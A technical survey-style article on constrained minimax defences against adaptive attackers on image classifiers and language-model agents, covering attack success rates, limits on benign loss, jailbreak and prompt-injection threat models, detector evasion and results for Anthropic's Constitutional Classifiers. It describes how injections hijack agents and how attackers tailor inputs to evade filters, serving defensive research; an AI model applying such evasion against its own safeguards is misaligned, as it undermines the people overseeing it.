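# Constrained minimax formulations of adversarial robustness against adaptive attackers

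## What problem does a constrained minimax defence solve?

Adversarial robustness is the study of how machine-learning systems behave when someone chooses their inputs to make them fail. A constrained minimax formulation treats defending such a system as an optimisation problem. The goal is to find, among the defences that degrade the system for honest users by no more than a set amount, the one that gives the most successful attacker the lowest success rate. "Minimax" is short for minimising a maximum. Researchers worked out much of the mathematics on image classifiers, where an attacker makes tiny changes to a picture to make the program mislabel it. The same problem now arises for large language models and for agents, which are language models that can also read email, browse the web and operate other software on a user's behalf.

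### Attackers, defenders and how to count success

The attacker wants a system to do something that its operator has ruled out. The defender, usually the developer or the operator, changes the system in advance to prevent this. With language models, the defender can adjust many things. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) lists, among others, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), filters, rules about which tools and data the model may access, and request rate limits. A single defence is one complete setting of all these.

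In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes an adversarial user who designs prompts that elicit objectionable content. In a prompt injection, a third party targets an honest user by placing text where an agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page. The attack works if the agent treats that untrusted text as an instruction. For example, an agent that should only summarise an inbox might forward a private document to a stranger.

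The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a defence for agents, uses the percentage of injection cases in which the agent completes the attacker's goal. The choice of denominator can greatly change the rate. If an attacker tries fifty wordings on every task and exactly one works each time, the ASR is 2 per cent by attempt and 100 per cent by task.

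Benign loss is how much worse the defended system serves honest users than the undefended one, for example because it refuses harmless requests or fails tasks it used to finish. *PIPETTE* (2026), on hardening agents against prompt injection, measures benign performance as the fraction of attack-free runs in which the agent completes the user's task. The benign loss is then the undefended system's score minus the defended system's score. It can be slightly negative. In one test in *Kairos*, the agent completed 85.1 per cent of benign tasks with the defence and 82.7 per cent without it.

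Attackers also differ in how they respond to a defence. A static attacker chooses an attack before learning anything about the defence and does not change it afterwards. *PIPETTE* notes that machine-learning researchers have used "adaptive" for attackers who know the defence, while security researchers use it for attackers who refine their attack by interacting repeatedly with the target. It calls the first kind defence-adaptive and the second iterative-adaptive. An attacker can be both. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026), on securing agent workflows, tests an attacker who knows about the defence, watches how the agent reacts to each candidate injection, and revises the injection within a fixed number of queries.

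Knowing the defence helps an attacker because, as *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) explains, the attacker can tailor an injection to the rules by which the defence decides. Tailoring may also weaken the attack. When the researchers reworded injections to get past their own defence's checks, the injections succeeded less often against a system with no defence. An attack's strength therefore depends on the system it targets, so any statement of the problem has to score attacker and defence as a pair.

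### The problem in symbols

The constrained minimax problem is

$$\min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \; \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \mathrm{ASR}(d,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U(\text{undefended}) - U(d) \le \varepsilon .$$

The problem is to choose a defence *d* that minimises the supremum, over attackers *a*, of the success rate of *a* against *d*. The defence may reduce performance on benign use by at most epsilon.

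- $d$ is a defence, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of defences that the defender could deploy.
- $a$ is an attacker, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the attacker class, meaning all the attackers that the defence must withstand. The defender fixes the class by stating the attackers' goal, knowledge, access and budget.
- $\mathrm{ASR}(d,a)$ is the success rate of that attacker against that defence.
- $\sup$ is the supremum, the least number that no attacker in the class exceeds. If attackers with ever larger budgets succeed 59, 59.9 and 59.99 per cent of the time, and so on without end, the supremum is 60 per cent even though none of them reaches it.
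- $U$ is performance on benign use, so the difference on the left of the condition is the benign loss.
- $\varepsilon$ is the loss limit, the largest benign loss that the defender accepts. A defence within the limit is feasible.

The formula nests one problem inside another. The inner problem is to find the strongest attack on a fixed defence, which gives a single number for each defence. The outer problem is to find the feasible defence with the smallest number.

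Because the supremum is taken after *d* is chosen, each defence faces the attacker who is worst for it. A defence that works only while it is secret therefore performs badly if the class includes attackers who know about it. *PIPETTE* explicitly assumes an attacker who knows the agent's architecture, its input format and the defence mechanism.

The condition on benign loss, by contrast, does not depend on the attacker, because *U* describes sessions without an attack. For jailbreaks this omits little, because the user in an attacked session is the attacker. With prompt injection, the attacked session also has an honest user, whose work the formula does not count. *Kairos* gives results for a defence on AgentDyn, a set of open-ended agent tasks, where this omission is large. The defence reduced attack success to 1.7 per cent, against 37.8 per cent reported for the undefended agent, and benign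 performance fell only from 53.3 to 51.7 per cent. In the attacked sessions, however, the share of user tasks that the agent completed fell from 55.5 to 37.1 per cent. A defender with a loss limit of 2 points would accept this defence, and the calculation would not include the 18-point drop. To limit that drop, the defender has to add a second condition.

### A worked example

The following table uses invented numbers. It gives the ASR, as a percentage of attacked tasks, of three attackers against four defences. The static attacker replays a fixed collection of attacks. The query-based attacker starts without knowledge of the defence but revises the attack after every response. The fully informed attacker knows the defence and can also revise the attack. The undefended system completes every benign task, so a benign loss of 100 means that the defended system completes none of them.

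| Defence (invented figures) | Static attacker | Query-based attacker | Fully informed attacker | Worst case | Benign loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40 | 80 | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Filter | 2 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 1 |
| Hardened model | 5 | 30 | 60 | 60 | 3 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Without a limit on lost utility, refusing every request is optimal, because it reduces worst-case attack success to 0 even though it makes the system useless. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), on agents that learn security policies from experience, justifies its own limit on the same grounds, that unconditional refusal attains zero attack success and zero utility.

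At ε = 2, the hardened model and blanket refusal both exceed the limit. Of the two remaining options, the filter is better, with a worst case of 90 against 95 for no defence, but a fully informed attacker still succeeds against it nine times in ten. At ε = 5, the hardened model is also feasible and is the best choice, with a worst case of 60. Raising the limit can only add defences to the feasible set, so the best achievable worst case never gets worse as ε grows. In this example it is 95 for limits below 1, falls to 90 at 1 and to 60 at 3, and stays at 60 until the limit allows a total loss, which makes blanket refusal feasible.

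Suppose the defender keeps ε = 5 but tests only with the static attacker. The feasible defences now score 40, 2 and 5, so the filter looks three points better than the hardened model. A defender who relies on these scores deploys the filter, which has a worst case of 90, when a defence with a worst case of 60 was available. At ε = 2 the same test happens to select the right defence, but it still puts the filter's ASR at 2 when the worst attacker reaches 90.

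How much static tests mislead in practice varies. *Only What You've Signed up For* treats its static results as a test against weaker attackers and focuses mainly on adaptive attacks. When a language model selected the security policy, the adaptive attacker succeeded in around 10 per cent of the banking scenarios, more often than the static attacks had, and never in the other three groups of tasks. The paper also cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences tested. A defender cannot tell from the static score alone whether adaptive attacks will succeed rarely or most of the time.

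Measured results also show the dependence on ε. In the test where the undefended agent completed 82.7 per cent of benign tasks, *Kairos* compares several rival defences. The prompt-based ones preserved the agent's usefulness but barely reduced attack success. A detector model and CaMeL, another published defence, reduced attack success, but the agent completed fewer than half of the benign tasks, a benign loss of more than 30 points. Which group is better therefore depends on the loss limit. The paper's own defence avoids this trade-off in that test, reducing attack success from 47.0 to 2.7 per cent with no benign loss. These rates cover only the attacks that the researchers ran, so they correspond to single cells of the table above and do not establish the values in the "worst case" column. With three invented attackers, that column is the largest number in each row, but a realistic attacker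 class contains far more attackers than anyone can try.

### Where the formulation comes from

The minimax rule comes from statistics. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considers an experimenter who must choose a decision rule δ without knowing which probability distribution *F* governs the data. The risk *r(F, δ)* combines the expected loss from wrong decisions with the cost of experimentation, and a minimax rule is one whose largest risk over all *F* is no greater than that of any other rule. Replacing δ with a defence, *F* with an attacker and the risk with the ASR gives the formula above without its loss limit. Wald traces the basic ideas to a 1939 paper and the connection with game theory to *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945); a biography from the University of St Andrews notes some disagreement over how much the minimax principle owed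 to John von Neumann's 1928 work on games. Wald treats Nature as the experimenter's opponent, but concedes that it can hardly be said to want the risk to be large, and calls it only "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. That reservation is much weaker when the opponent is a person with a goal. Wald also allows for constraints. Statisticians already capped the probability of one type of error while reducing another, and he thought such "bounding conditions" might be desirable when errors differ completely in kind, such as loss of life and loss of money.

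Machine learning took up the worst case with a deliberate opponent in mind. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, set up a game in which one player builds a classifier and the other deletes up to *K* features from each example, choosing the deletions that do the most harm. Spam filtering was one of their applications, because spammers change their wording in reaction to filters. They had to cap *K*, since an opponent who may delete every feature leaves no data to classify. For their linear classifiers the inner problem has a simple answer (delete the *K* features that contribute most to the correct decision), so a standard quadratic program solves the whole game. Deep neural networks offer no such shortcut. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training for them as

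$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big],$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters, *x* for an image with correct label *y*, δ for a change to the image from an allowed set *S*, and *L* for the penalty for a wrong answer. They described it as an inner maximisation, which is the attack, and an outer minimisation, which is the training. This objective has a worst case but no explicit limit on benign loss. It does put some pressure on ordinary accuracy, because the allowed changes include no change at all and a wrong answer therefore counts against the network even without an attack. That pressure did not prevent a loss. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs, a wide network reached 95.2 per cent accuracy after ordinary training, while the robustly trained one reached 87.3 per cent on unaltered images and 45.8 per cent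 under the strongest attack in the test. Some small networks, when Mądry and colleagues trained them against a strong attacker, ended up giving every image the same label. No alteration can change such a network's answer, which makes it the image classifier's version of refusing everything.

Robey, in a thesis chapter based on joint work from 2021, adds the missing condition by setting a constrained problem beside the unconstrained one. The constrained problem minimises the worst-case loss while keeping the average loss on unaltered data below a stated level ρ, so its solution is the most robust classifier among those that perform well on ordinary data. For language-model systems, Dutta and colleagues give a formula close to the one in this section. Their defender minimises the probability that a session contains at least one undesired outcome, against the worst attacker within a budget,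 while keeping expected utility in benign sessions at or above a threshold τ. The objective also has separate penalties for defences that are expensive and defences that let an attacker learn quickly about the system. If both penalties have zero weight and τ equals *U*(undefended) − ε, this becomes the constrained minimax problem with ASR counted by session. Dutta and colleagues offer their formula as a way to frame the design of defences, concede that the penalty for attacker learning is hard to estimate in real systems, and report no experiment that solves the problem.

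Other researchers constrain different quantities. In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026), the defender minimises the attacker's success within a fixed capacity, a single budget that represents training cost, computing time and the trade-off between safety and usefulness. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which studies attacks that unfold over a sequence of prompts, makes safety the hard constraint and has the defender maximise helpfulness among the defences that satisfy it. It does this because the equilibrium of the game between attacker and defender did not guarantee a useful system, which is the problem the table shows. With the invented figures, requiring a worst case of at most 60 again selects the hardened model, with a benign loss of 3. If the limit is 50, only refusing everything satisfies it.

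## How is the limit on benign loss written and enforced?

To apply a loss limit, a defender chooses a measure of harm to honest users, evaluates it on a sample of benign use, and adjusts the defence until the result falls within the limit. The natural measure depends on how the defence can affect users. A filter that only blocks or passes requests harms honest users when it blocks them, so the usual limit is a cap on its false-positive rate, the share of benign requests it flags. Retraining an image classifier can change any of its answers, so the limit is a minimum accuracy on unaltered images. For agents, the limit is a minimum share of benign tasks completed, which also counts failures without a refusal, such as a task that stalls because the defence blocked one tool call.

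Meeting a limit in one of these forms does not guarantee meeting it in another. Suppose a filter checks each of the 20 tool calls in a task and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of harmless calls, independently of one another. About 18 per cent of benign tasks then have at least one call wrongly blocked (1 − 0.99²⁰). If one such block ruins a task, the filter meets a 2 per cent cap on false positives but loses about nine times as many tasks as a 2-point limit on lost tasks allows.

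A cost cap limits computing time, delay or money. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that screen the inputs and outputs of Anthropic's Claude models, and it sets practical requirements alongside robustness. The filters must add little computation or delay, let the answer reach the user while the model is still writing it, and produce few false positives. Separate limits suit these requirements better than a single total, under which a filter could make up for blocking many people by using little computation.

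### Capping false alarms

The false-positive cap is the oldest of these limits. It is the statisticians' practice that Wald mentioned, known as the Neyman–Pearson criterion:

$$\max_{\text{rule}} \; P(\text{flag} \mid \text{attack}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{flag} \mid \text{benign}) \le \alpha .$$

If the defender knows the probability that an attacker sends each message *m*, $f_1(m)$, and the probability that an honest user sends it, $f_0(m)$, the best rule flags a message when the ratio $f_1(m)/f_0(m)$ exceeds a threshold. The defender sets the threshold so that the rule flags a share α of benign messages. This solves the constrained problem for an attacker class with one member, whose messages always follow $f_1$.

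A real attacker can change $f_1$. Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, model an attacker who sits between the user and the detector, knows whether the user is normal or abnormal, and may rewrite the messages. The attacker minimises the detection rate plus a cost *c* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the rewritten messages depart from the original distribution. Against a passive detector, which keeps using the old densities, the best attack leaves normal users' messages alone and moves abnormal ones out of the region that the detector flags. A detection rate of *P* then becomes

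$$\frac{P e^{-1/c}}{P e^{-1/c} + 1 - P}.$$

With *P* at 90 per cent, a cost of 0.5 lowers detection to 55 per cent and a cost of 0.2 lowers it to about 6 per cent. The false-alarm rate stays at α because normal messages have not changed, so a defender who monitors only the limit sees nothing wrong. Hu and colleagues also study a proactive detector, which is designed to account for the manipulation. It detects more than the passive one but less than a detector that no attacker interferes with. Both results assume that the detector starts from correct densities, which a defender of a language model does not have.

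### What a small false-positive rate means when attacks are rare

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is an attack and a filter catches every attack. A million requests then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 benign requests. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the filter raises 9,999 false flags and 100 true ones, so 99 per cent of its flags are false. At 0.1 per cent, 91 per cent are false. The share falls to one half only when the false-positive rate is about 0.01 per cent, the same as the rate of attacks. If the filter misses some attacks, a larger share of its flags is false at each of these rates.

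Whether this matters depends on what happens after a flag. If the filter only refuses that one answer, an honest user faces a 1 per cent chance of refusal per request, however many attackers there are. If staff read flagged conversations or close the accounts involved, 99 in every 100 of their cases are mistakes. A defender who plans to do either has to derive the cap from the expected rate of attacks, because a round figure such as 1 per cent will usually be far too loose.

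### A limit and a penalty choose different defences

Instead of fixing a limit, a defender can put a price on benign loss and minimise

$$\text{worst-case ASR} + \lambda \times \text{benign loss},$$

where λ is the number of points of attack success that one point of benign loss is worth. The following scores apply this rule to the four invented defences from the worked example, whose worst cases were 95, 90, 60 and 0 and whose benign losses were 0, 1, 3 and 100.

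| λ | No defence | Filter | Hardened model | Refuse everything | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95 | 90.5 | 61.5 | 50 | Refuse everything |
| 5 | 95 | 95 | 75 | 500 | Hardened model |
| 10 | 95 | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | Hardened model |
| 15 | 95 | 105 | 105 | 1,500 | No defence |
| 20 | 95 | 110 | 120 | 2,000 | No defence |

No value of λ makes the filter the best choice. Its total is lower than that of no defence only if 90 + λ < 95, so λ must be below 5. Its total is lower than the hardened model's only if 90 + λ < 60 + 3λ, so λ must be above 15. Yet with a limit of ε = 2, the filter is the best single defence on the list.

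A plot of worst-case ASR against benign loss explains the miss. A straight line from no defence to the hardened model passes through 83.3 at a benign loss of 1, and the filter, at 90, lies above that line. Minimising a weighted sum amounts to sliding a straight edge up from below until it touches a point, with λ setting the slope. The edge can only touch points on the lower outer boundary of the plot, and the filter sits in a dent behind it. (A defender who picks at random between no defence and the hardened model can reach the line itself.)

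A penalty suits a defender who would trade attack success for benign loss at a fixed rate. Such a defender has no reason to want the filter, which adds 5 points of security for 1 point of loss, when the hardened model adds 35 for 3. A hard limit also oddly treats a loss of 1.9 as no worse than a loss of 0, but a loss of 2.1 as unacceptable. The limit is the right form when it comes from outside the calculation, for example from a contract or a product decision, or when nobody can defend an exchange rate between the two harms, as with Wald's loss of life and loss of money.

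Even then, optimisers usually enforce the limit through a price. The standard device is the Lagrange multiplier, which turns the constraint into a term of the objective:

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \min_{d} \; \big[ \text{worst-case ASR}(d) + \lambda \, (\text{benign loss}(d) - \varepsilon) \big].$$

For any fixed λ, the inner part is the penalty problem, but λ now rises while the loss exceeds the limit and falls while the loss is below it. In the example with ε = 2, any λ between 0.62 and 11.67 selects the hardened model, whose loss of 3 is too large, so λ rises. Above 11.67 it selects no defence, whose loss is 0, so λ falls. The process alternates between these two and never selects the filter. It settles on a value of 71.7, while the best feasible single defence has a worst case of 90. The difference of 18.3 is called a duality gap.

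### Training a classifier under a limit

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, the joint work behind Robey's thesis chapter, apply multipliers to that chapter's constrained problem, where this gap is small. For *N* training images they solve

$$\max_{\nu \ge 0} \; \min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(f_\theta(x_n+\delta), y_n) + \nu \big( \ell(f_\theta(x_n), y_n) - \rho \big) \Big],$$

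where $f_\theta$ is the network, $\ell$ its loss, Δ the set of allowed changes δ to an image, ρ the limit on the average loss for unaltered images, and ν the multiplier.

They prove that, with high probability, the value of this problem is close to that of the constrained one, and that at least one of its solutions nearly meets the limit. The central assumption is that for any two networks in the class and any weighting, some third network in the class gives nearly the weighted average of their outputs. A list of four defences lacks this property because nothing on it lies between no defence and the hardened model, but a large family of neural networks may come close to having it. The proof also needs a convex loss, a network that meets the limit with some margin, and training averages close to the true averages. For the worst-case loss, they offer growing evidence that the last condition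 holds, but no general proof.

The training algorithm repeats three operations:

- It looks for damaging changes to a batch of images. From the current change it takes several steps in the direction that raises the logarithm of the loss, adds random noise at each step, and pulls the result back into the allowed set.
- It adjusts the network to reduce the loss on the altered images plus ν times the loss on the originals.
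- It adds to ν a small multiple of the amount by which the average loss on the originals exceeds ρ. If that loss is below ρ, ν shrinks, though never below zero.

The noise in the first operation lets it sample changes to an image instead of searching for the single worst one, which is hard to find because the loss has many local maxima. Robey and colleagues show that an average over a probability distribution that favours high-loss changes can replace the maximum. The best such distribution in theory ignores every change whose loss falls below a cutoff, but in practice they set the cutoff to zero, so the probability of drawing a change is proportional to its loss. They draw the samples with Langevin Monte Carlo, which is gradient ascent with noise. Without the noise, it reduces to projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack in adversarial training.

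TRADES, one of the baselines, trains the network with a penalty added to the ordinary loss. The penalty is a fixed multiple of how far the network's output moves between an image and an altered copy. The designer picks the multiple by hand, and it does not correspond to any particular accuracy, so reaching a given accuracy floor takes repeated training runs. The next table gives some of the CIFAR-10 results for one network design, with each colour value of a pixel allowed to change by at most 8 steps out of 255.

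| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.0 | 0.01 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 83.8 | 48.1 |
| TRADES | 80.7 | 49.6 |
| Constrained, ρ = 0.5 | 86.0 | 48.4 |
| Constrained, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0 | 50.1 |
| Constrained, ρ = 1.0 | 82.1 | 51.7 |
| Same algorithm, ν fixed at 0.1 | 86.4 | 49.5 |
| Same algorithm, ν fixed at 1.0 | 84.5 | 45.8 |

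These results date from 2021 and cover a single attack, so they don't show how the methods compare on the benchmark today. As expected of a limit, loosening ρ from 0.5 to 1.0 lowered ordinary accuracy by about 4 points and raised accuracy under attack by about 3. The constrained method with ρ = 0.8 also beat TRADES on both measures. The evidence that updating the multiplier ν produced these results is weaker. Robey and colleagues conclude from their fixed-weight runs that the strong results rely on updating ν, but the run with ν fixed at 0.1 did better on both measures than the constrained run with ρ = 0.5. Updating ν gave higher accuracy under attack only in runs that lost some ordinary accuracy, and the researchers report no fixed weight below 0.1. Updating ν is clearly convenient, though, because the designer sets the acceptable loss and the algorithm finds the weight.

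Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, explain that a model can overfit its constraints as well as its answers, so one should expect a limit met in training to be slightly violated on new data. They treat training as a game in which one player adjusts the model on the training data and the other adjusts the constraint multipliers on separate validation data. The second player has little room to overfit because it sets only one multiplier per constraint, while the model has millions of parameters. Capping false positives is also difficult because the false-positive rate is based on a count, which changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient. The first player therefore uses a smooth upper bound on the rate, while the second uses the true count.

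### Losses that a refusal count misses

Language-model defenders have also used the weighted sum. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, propose a threat model called D-SEC in which attackers and honest users hold separate sessions with the same defended application. The developer maximises

$$(1-w) \times \text{security} + w \times \text{utility},$$

with *w* between 0 and 1. Security is the share of attackers who never succeed during a session, and utility is the share of honest sessions without a blocked request. When both are shares, this is the same as minimising ASR plus λ times benign loss with λ = *w*/(1 − *w*), so the weighted sum has the same blind spot as the penalty. It also averages over the attackers who happened to turn up, whereas the minimax problem takes the strongest.

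The attackers were players of Gandalf, an online game run by the security company Lakera, in which people try to talk a language model into revealing a password. Between October and early November 2024, 15,448 players submitted 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions. The researchers randomly assigned players to one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of application, and shuffled the order of the intermediate defences. To measure utility, they used 1,000 ordinary chatbot prompts and 60 handwritten borderline ones, which were legitimate requests worded so that they might set off a defence.

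Their most important result for the loss limit is that a defence inside the model can change the answers honest users get even when it blocks nothing. A filter outside the model changes an answer only by blocking it, whereas instructions in the system prompt act on every answer. With a long defensive system prompt, the models' answers to honest users were markedly shorter than those of the undefended models and differed in content. A brief defensive prompt had a smaller effect of the same kind. A cap on refusals would not count these changes as a loss. However, length and similarity are only proxies for quality. Some of the shorter answers may have been just as good, and a firmer conclusion would need people to grade them.

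Pfister and colleagues also searched for the best way to combine three defences: a check for forbidden strings, a second language model acting as a judge, and the long system prompt. Only 14.5 per cent of the attacks in that test were blocked by all three, so the defences catch different attacks. Blocking a request when any one defence flags it is therefore safer, but it also stops more benign requests. There are only 256 possible rules for combining three yes-or-no verdicts, so the researchers could score every one. An exhaustive search like this makes the weighted sum unnecessary, because the defender can discard every rule that breaks the limit and choose the safest of the rest. It would also find rules that no weight selects.

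The researchers tested one rule based on session history, which shuts a session down after a set number of flags. With a threshold of three flags and the combined defence, it stopped 75 per cent of the attacks that had got past all the individual checks. The effect on honest users is hard to judge from this test, because the researchers built the honest sessions from unrelated prompts drawn at random and gave them the same lengths as attackers' sessions.

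### A deployed filter and its measured cost

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers show how a developer handles such limits in a product. These filters are language models trained to recognise dangerous content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates their training examples using a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. In automated tests of the 2025 version, Sharma and colleagues found that the system refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts with the filters and 14 per cent without them. The filters also increased refusals on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 per cent. Anthropic's web summary, *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

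That project's best-known result comes from an early prototype of the filter. Participants in a bounty programme attacked the prototype for an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that draws detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions. But the prototype refused far more honest requests than the later version, which raised refusals by 0.38 points and had only automated tests. The human test therefore provides little evidence about the later version's worst case. Evidence for a constrained defence has to come from attacks on the same system that meets the limit.

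The successor paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the constrained problem because it compares two designs at the same benign loss, which few comparisons of defences do. The researchers set the thresholds so that each design refused 0.1 per cent of requests in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The older design examined inputs and outputs separately, and attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries. The newer one read each output together with its input, and attackers found 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. Two events are too few for a precise ratio, and the two filters protected different Claude models, although the researchers do not expect that to matter much.

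The new design took 50 per cent more computation to run, so the remaining work focused on the computation cap. In the next version, a small classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10 per cent of them to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. The first stage never refuses anyone, so its false alarms use computing time but don't deny honest users an answer. The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to signals the guarded model has already computed. It uses less than a fortieth of the computation of the single classifier, and Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1 per cent.

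In a shadow deployment, where the classifiers read real traffic without acting on it, this system flagged 0.05 per cent of exchanges. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were an attack, at least four in five of those flags would be false. In 1,700 hours of attacks on the system, nobody found a strategy that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. For the two-stage version without probes, Cunningham and colleagues note that experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The security figure therefore reflects only what particular people managed to find, whereas the refusal rate was measured on real traffic.

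### Making zero attack success the limit

Sometimes the defender would rather cap missed attacks than false alarms. Hu and colleagues give the example of scanning web services for vulnerabilities, where missing a fault may be worse than a false alarm, so the detector should cap misses and minimise false alarms. *Reflections and Fragments* caps attack success at zero and maximises helpfulness to the worst-served type of honest user.

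The attacks in question are mosaics, in which the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces that look innocent one by one. The same prompt may be a useful question in one conversation and the last piece of a mosaic in another. A defender that sees only the current prompt must treat both alike, so zero failure forces it to refuse the honest user too. Looking back over a fixed number of prompts does not help in general, because the telling piece may lie further back. The proposed remedy is a watchman, a running record that the system updates at every turn and consults together with the current prompt. The defender refuses when the record marks an answer as risky and otherwise gives a useful answer. The paper proves that this policy never fails and still helps honest users, under four conditions:

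- Refusing at every turn never causes harm.
- The record never gives the same state to two conversations when an answer is safe in one and unsafe in the other.
- Whenever an honest user needs an answer, giving it is safe.
- Honest users whose prompt and record look the same can all make use of the same answer.

The proof considers the last real answer in a conversation. That answer is marked safe in the record, which by definition means that no attack can succeed if the defender refuses from then on. The defender did refuse from then on, so no attack can succeed. If the conversation has no real answer, the first condition applies.

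The theorem depends heavily on the third condition, which fails when a chemist and a poisoner send the same prompts in the same order, because the answer the chemist needs is then unsafe. The theorem therefore removes the conflict between safety and helpfulness when forgetting causes it, but excludes by assumption the conflict caused by requests with two uses. Tracking *m* relevant pieces of information can require 2^m distinct states, although *m* bits are enough to store them. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the monitor is imperfect. If it misses an unsafe moment at most 1 per cent of the time, the bound on failure over ten turns is 10 per cent.

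The defenders in the experiments were language models trained by self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other, and none reached zero attack success. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and benign prompts, training a Qwen model reduced attack success from 15.4 to 7.3 per cent but raised refusals of benign prompts from 1.4 to 6.7 per cent. For a Gemma model, attack success fell from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent while benign refusals rose from 0.1 to 10.6 per cent. Neither model meets a strict zero-failure rule, so in practice a developer who starts from the reversed problem has to allow some attack success.

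### Whose benign traffic?

Whether a defence meets the limit can depend on which benign prompts are used to test it. The same Qwen defender's refusals rose by 0.3 points on the benign prompts that the researchers had written for their own dataset and by 5.3 points on WildJailbreak, so it would meet a 2-point limit only on the first set. Pfister and colleagues likewise found large differences between ordinary and borderline prompts for most of their defences.

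Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal signals. They set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5 per cent of a sample of benign prompts. When that sample was 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, one recent detector flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 per cent of real users' prompts, depending on the model it guarded. Thresholds set on equally small samples of real users' prompts produced fewer false positives, so chance does not explain the excess.

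Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought false positives back to about 5 per cent but lowered detection. On the Llama-2 model, the same detector's average detection rate over twelve families of attack fell from 96.5 to 57.0 per cent. At a 1 per cent limit, none of the four internal detectors averaged more than 41.6 per cent detection on any model. A small change in the limit could also determine whether a detector missed or caught most attacks in a single family. For one family, detection rose from 11.4 to 100 per cent as the false-positive rate moved from 5.4 to 7.6 per cent. The attackers in these tests were static, so an attacker who knew the detector could evade it more often.

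Measuring the average loss on real traffic is also not enough, because an average can hide who bears the loss. If a filter for chemical weapons flags 0.05 per cent of all exchanges, and all the flags fall on the 1 per cent of exchanges that concern chemistry, then chemists have 5 per cent of their requests refused and everyone else has none refused. *Reflections and Fragments* avoids this by maximising helpfulness to the worst-served type of user, but this lets one small group determine the whole defence. Setting a separate limit for each group is a compromise, but it requires a lot of data. To be 95 per cent confident that a group's false-positive rate is below 0.1 per cent, a defender has to test about 3,000 of that group's benign requests without a false flag. Testing 200 requests without a false flag only shows that the rate is below about 1.5 per cent.

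## How is a class of adaptive attackers specified?

The constrained minimax problem takes its worst case over a class of attackers, so its solution depends on which attackers the class includes. A defender specifies the class through six choices, which together form a threat model.

| Choice | Example of a narrow class | Example of a wide class |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Make the model output one fixed phrase | Cause any outcome on a list of forbidden ones |
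| What the attacker may alter | Each pixel of an image, very slightly | The whole prompt, or the model itself |
| Knowledge of the defence | None | The full design |
| Access to the model | Its final text | Its weights and gradients |
| Feedback | None | Every response, tool call and score |
| Budget | One attempt | Hundreds of thousands of queries |

### What the attacker wants and can change

An attacker's goal has to be precise enough that someone can tell from an attacked session whether the attacker succeeded. *PIPETTE* defines it as a function that takes the full record of an agent's actions and returns 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. Dutta and colleagues use a broader goal, a set of undesired outcomes that can include unsafe text, unauthorised tool actions and leaks of sensitive data.

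The choice of goal can greatly change the success rate. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* and mostly kept each defence's original test. Against one defence, the attacker only had to make the model output a fixed phrase. Against another, the attacker had to get past a detector and also make the model do a different task. The researchers therefore warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences.

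For images, the class usually limits how much an attacker can change each image. The limit of 8 steps out of 255 per colour value, used in the CIFAR-10 results above, keeps the image looking almost the same, so its correct label doesn't change. Text has no equally good measure of size, because adding "not" reverses the meaning of a sentence, while rewording a whole paragraph may leave its meaning intact.

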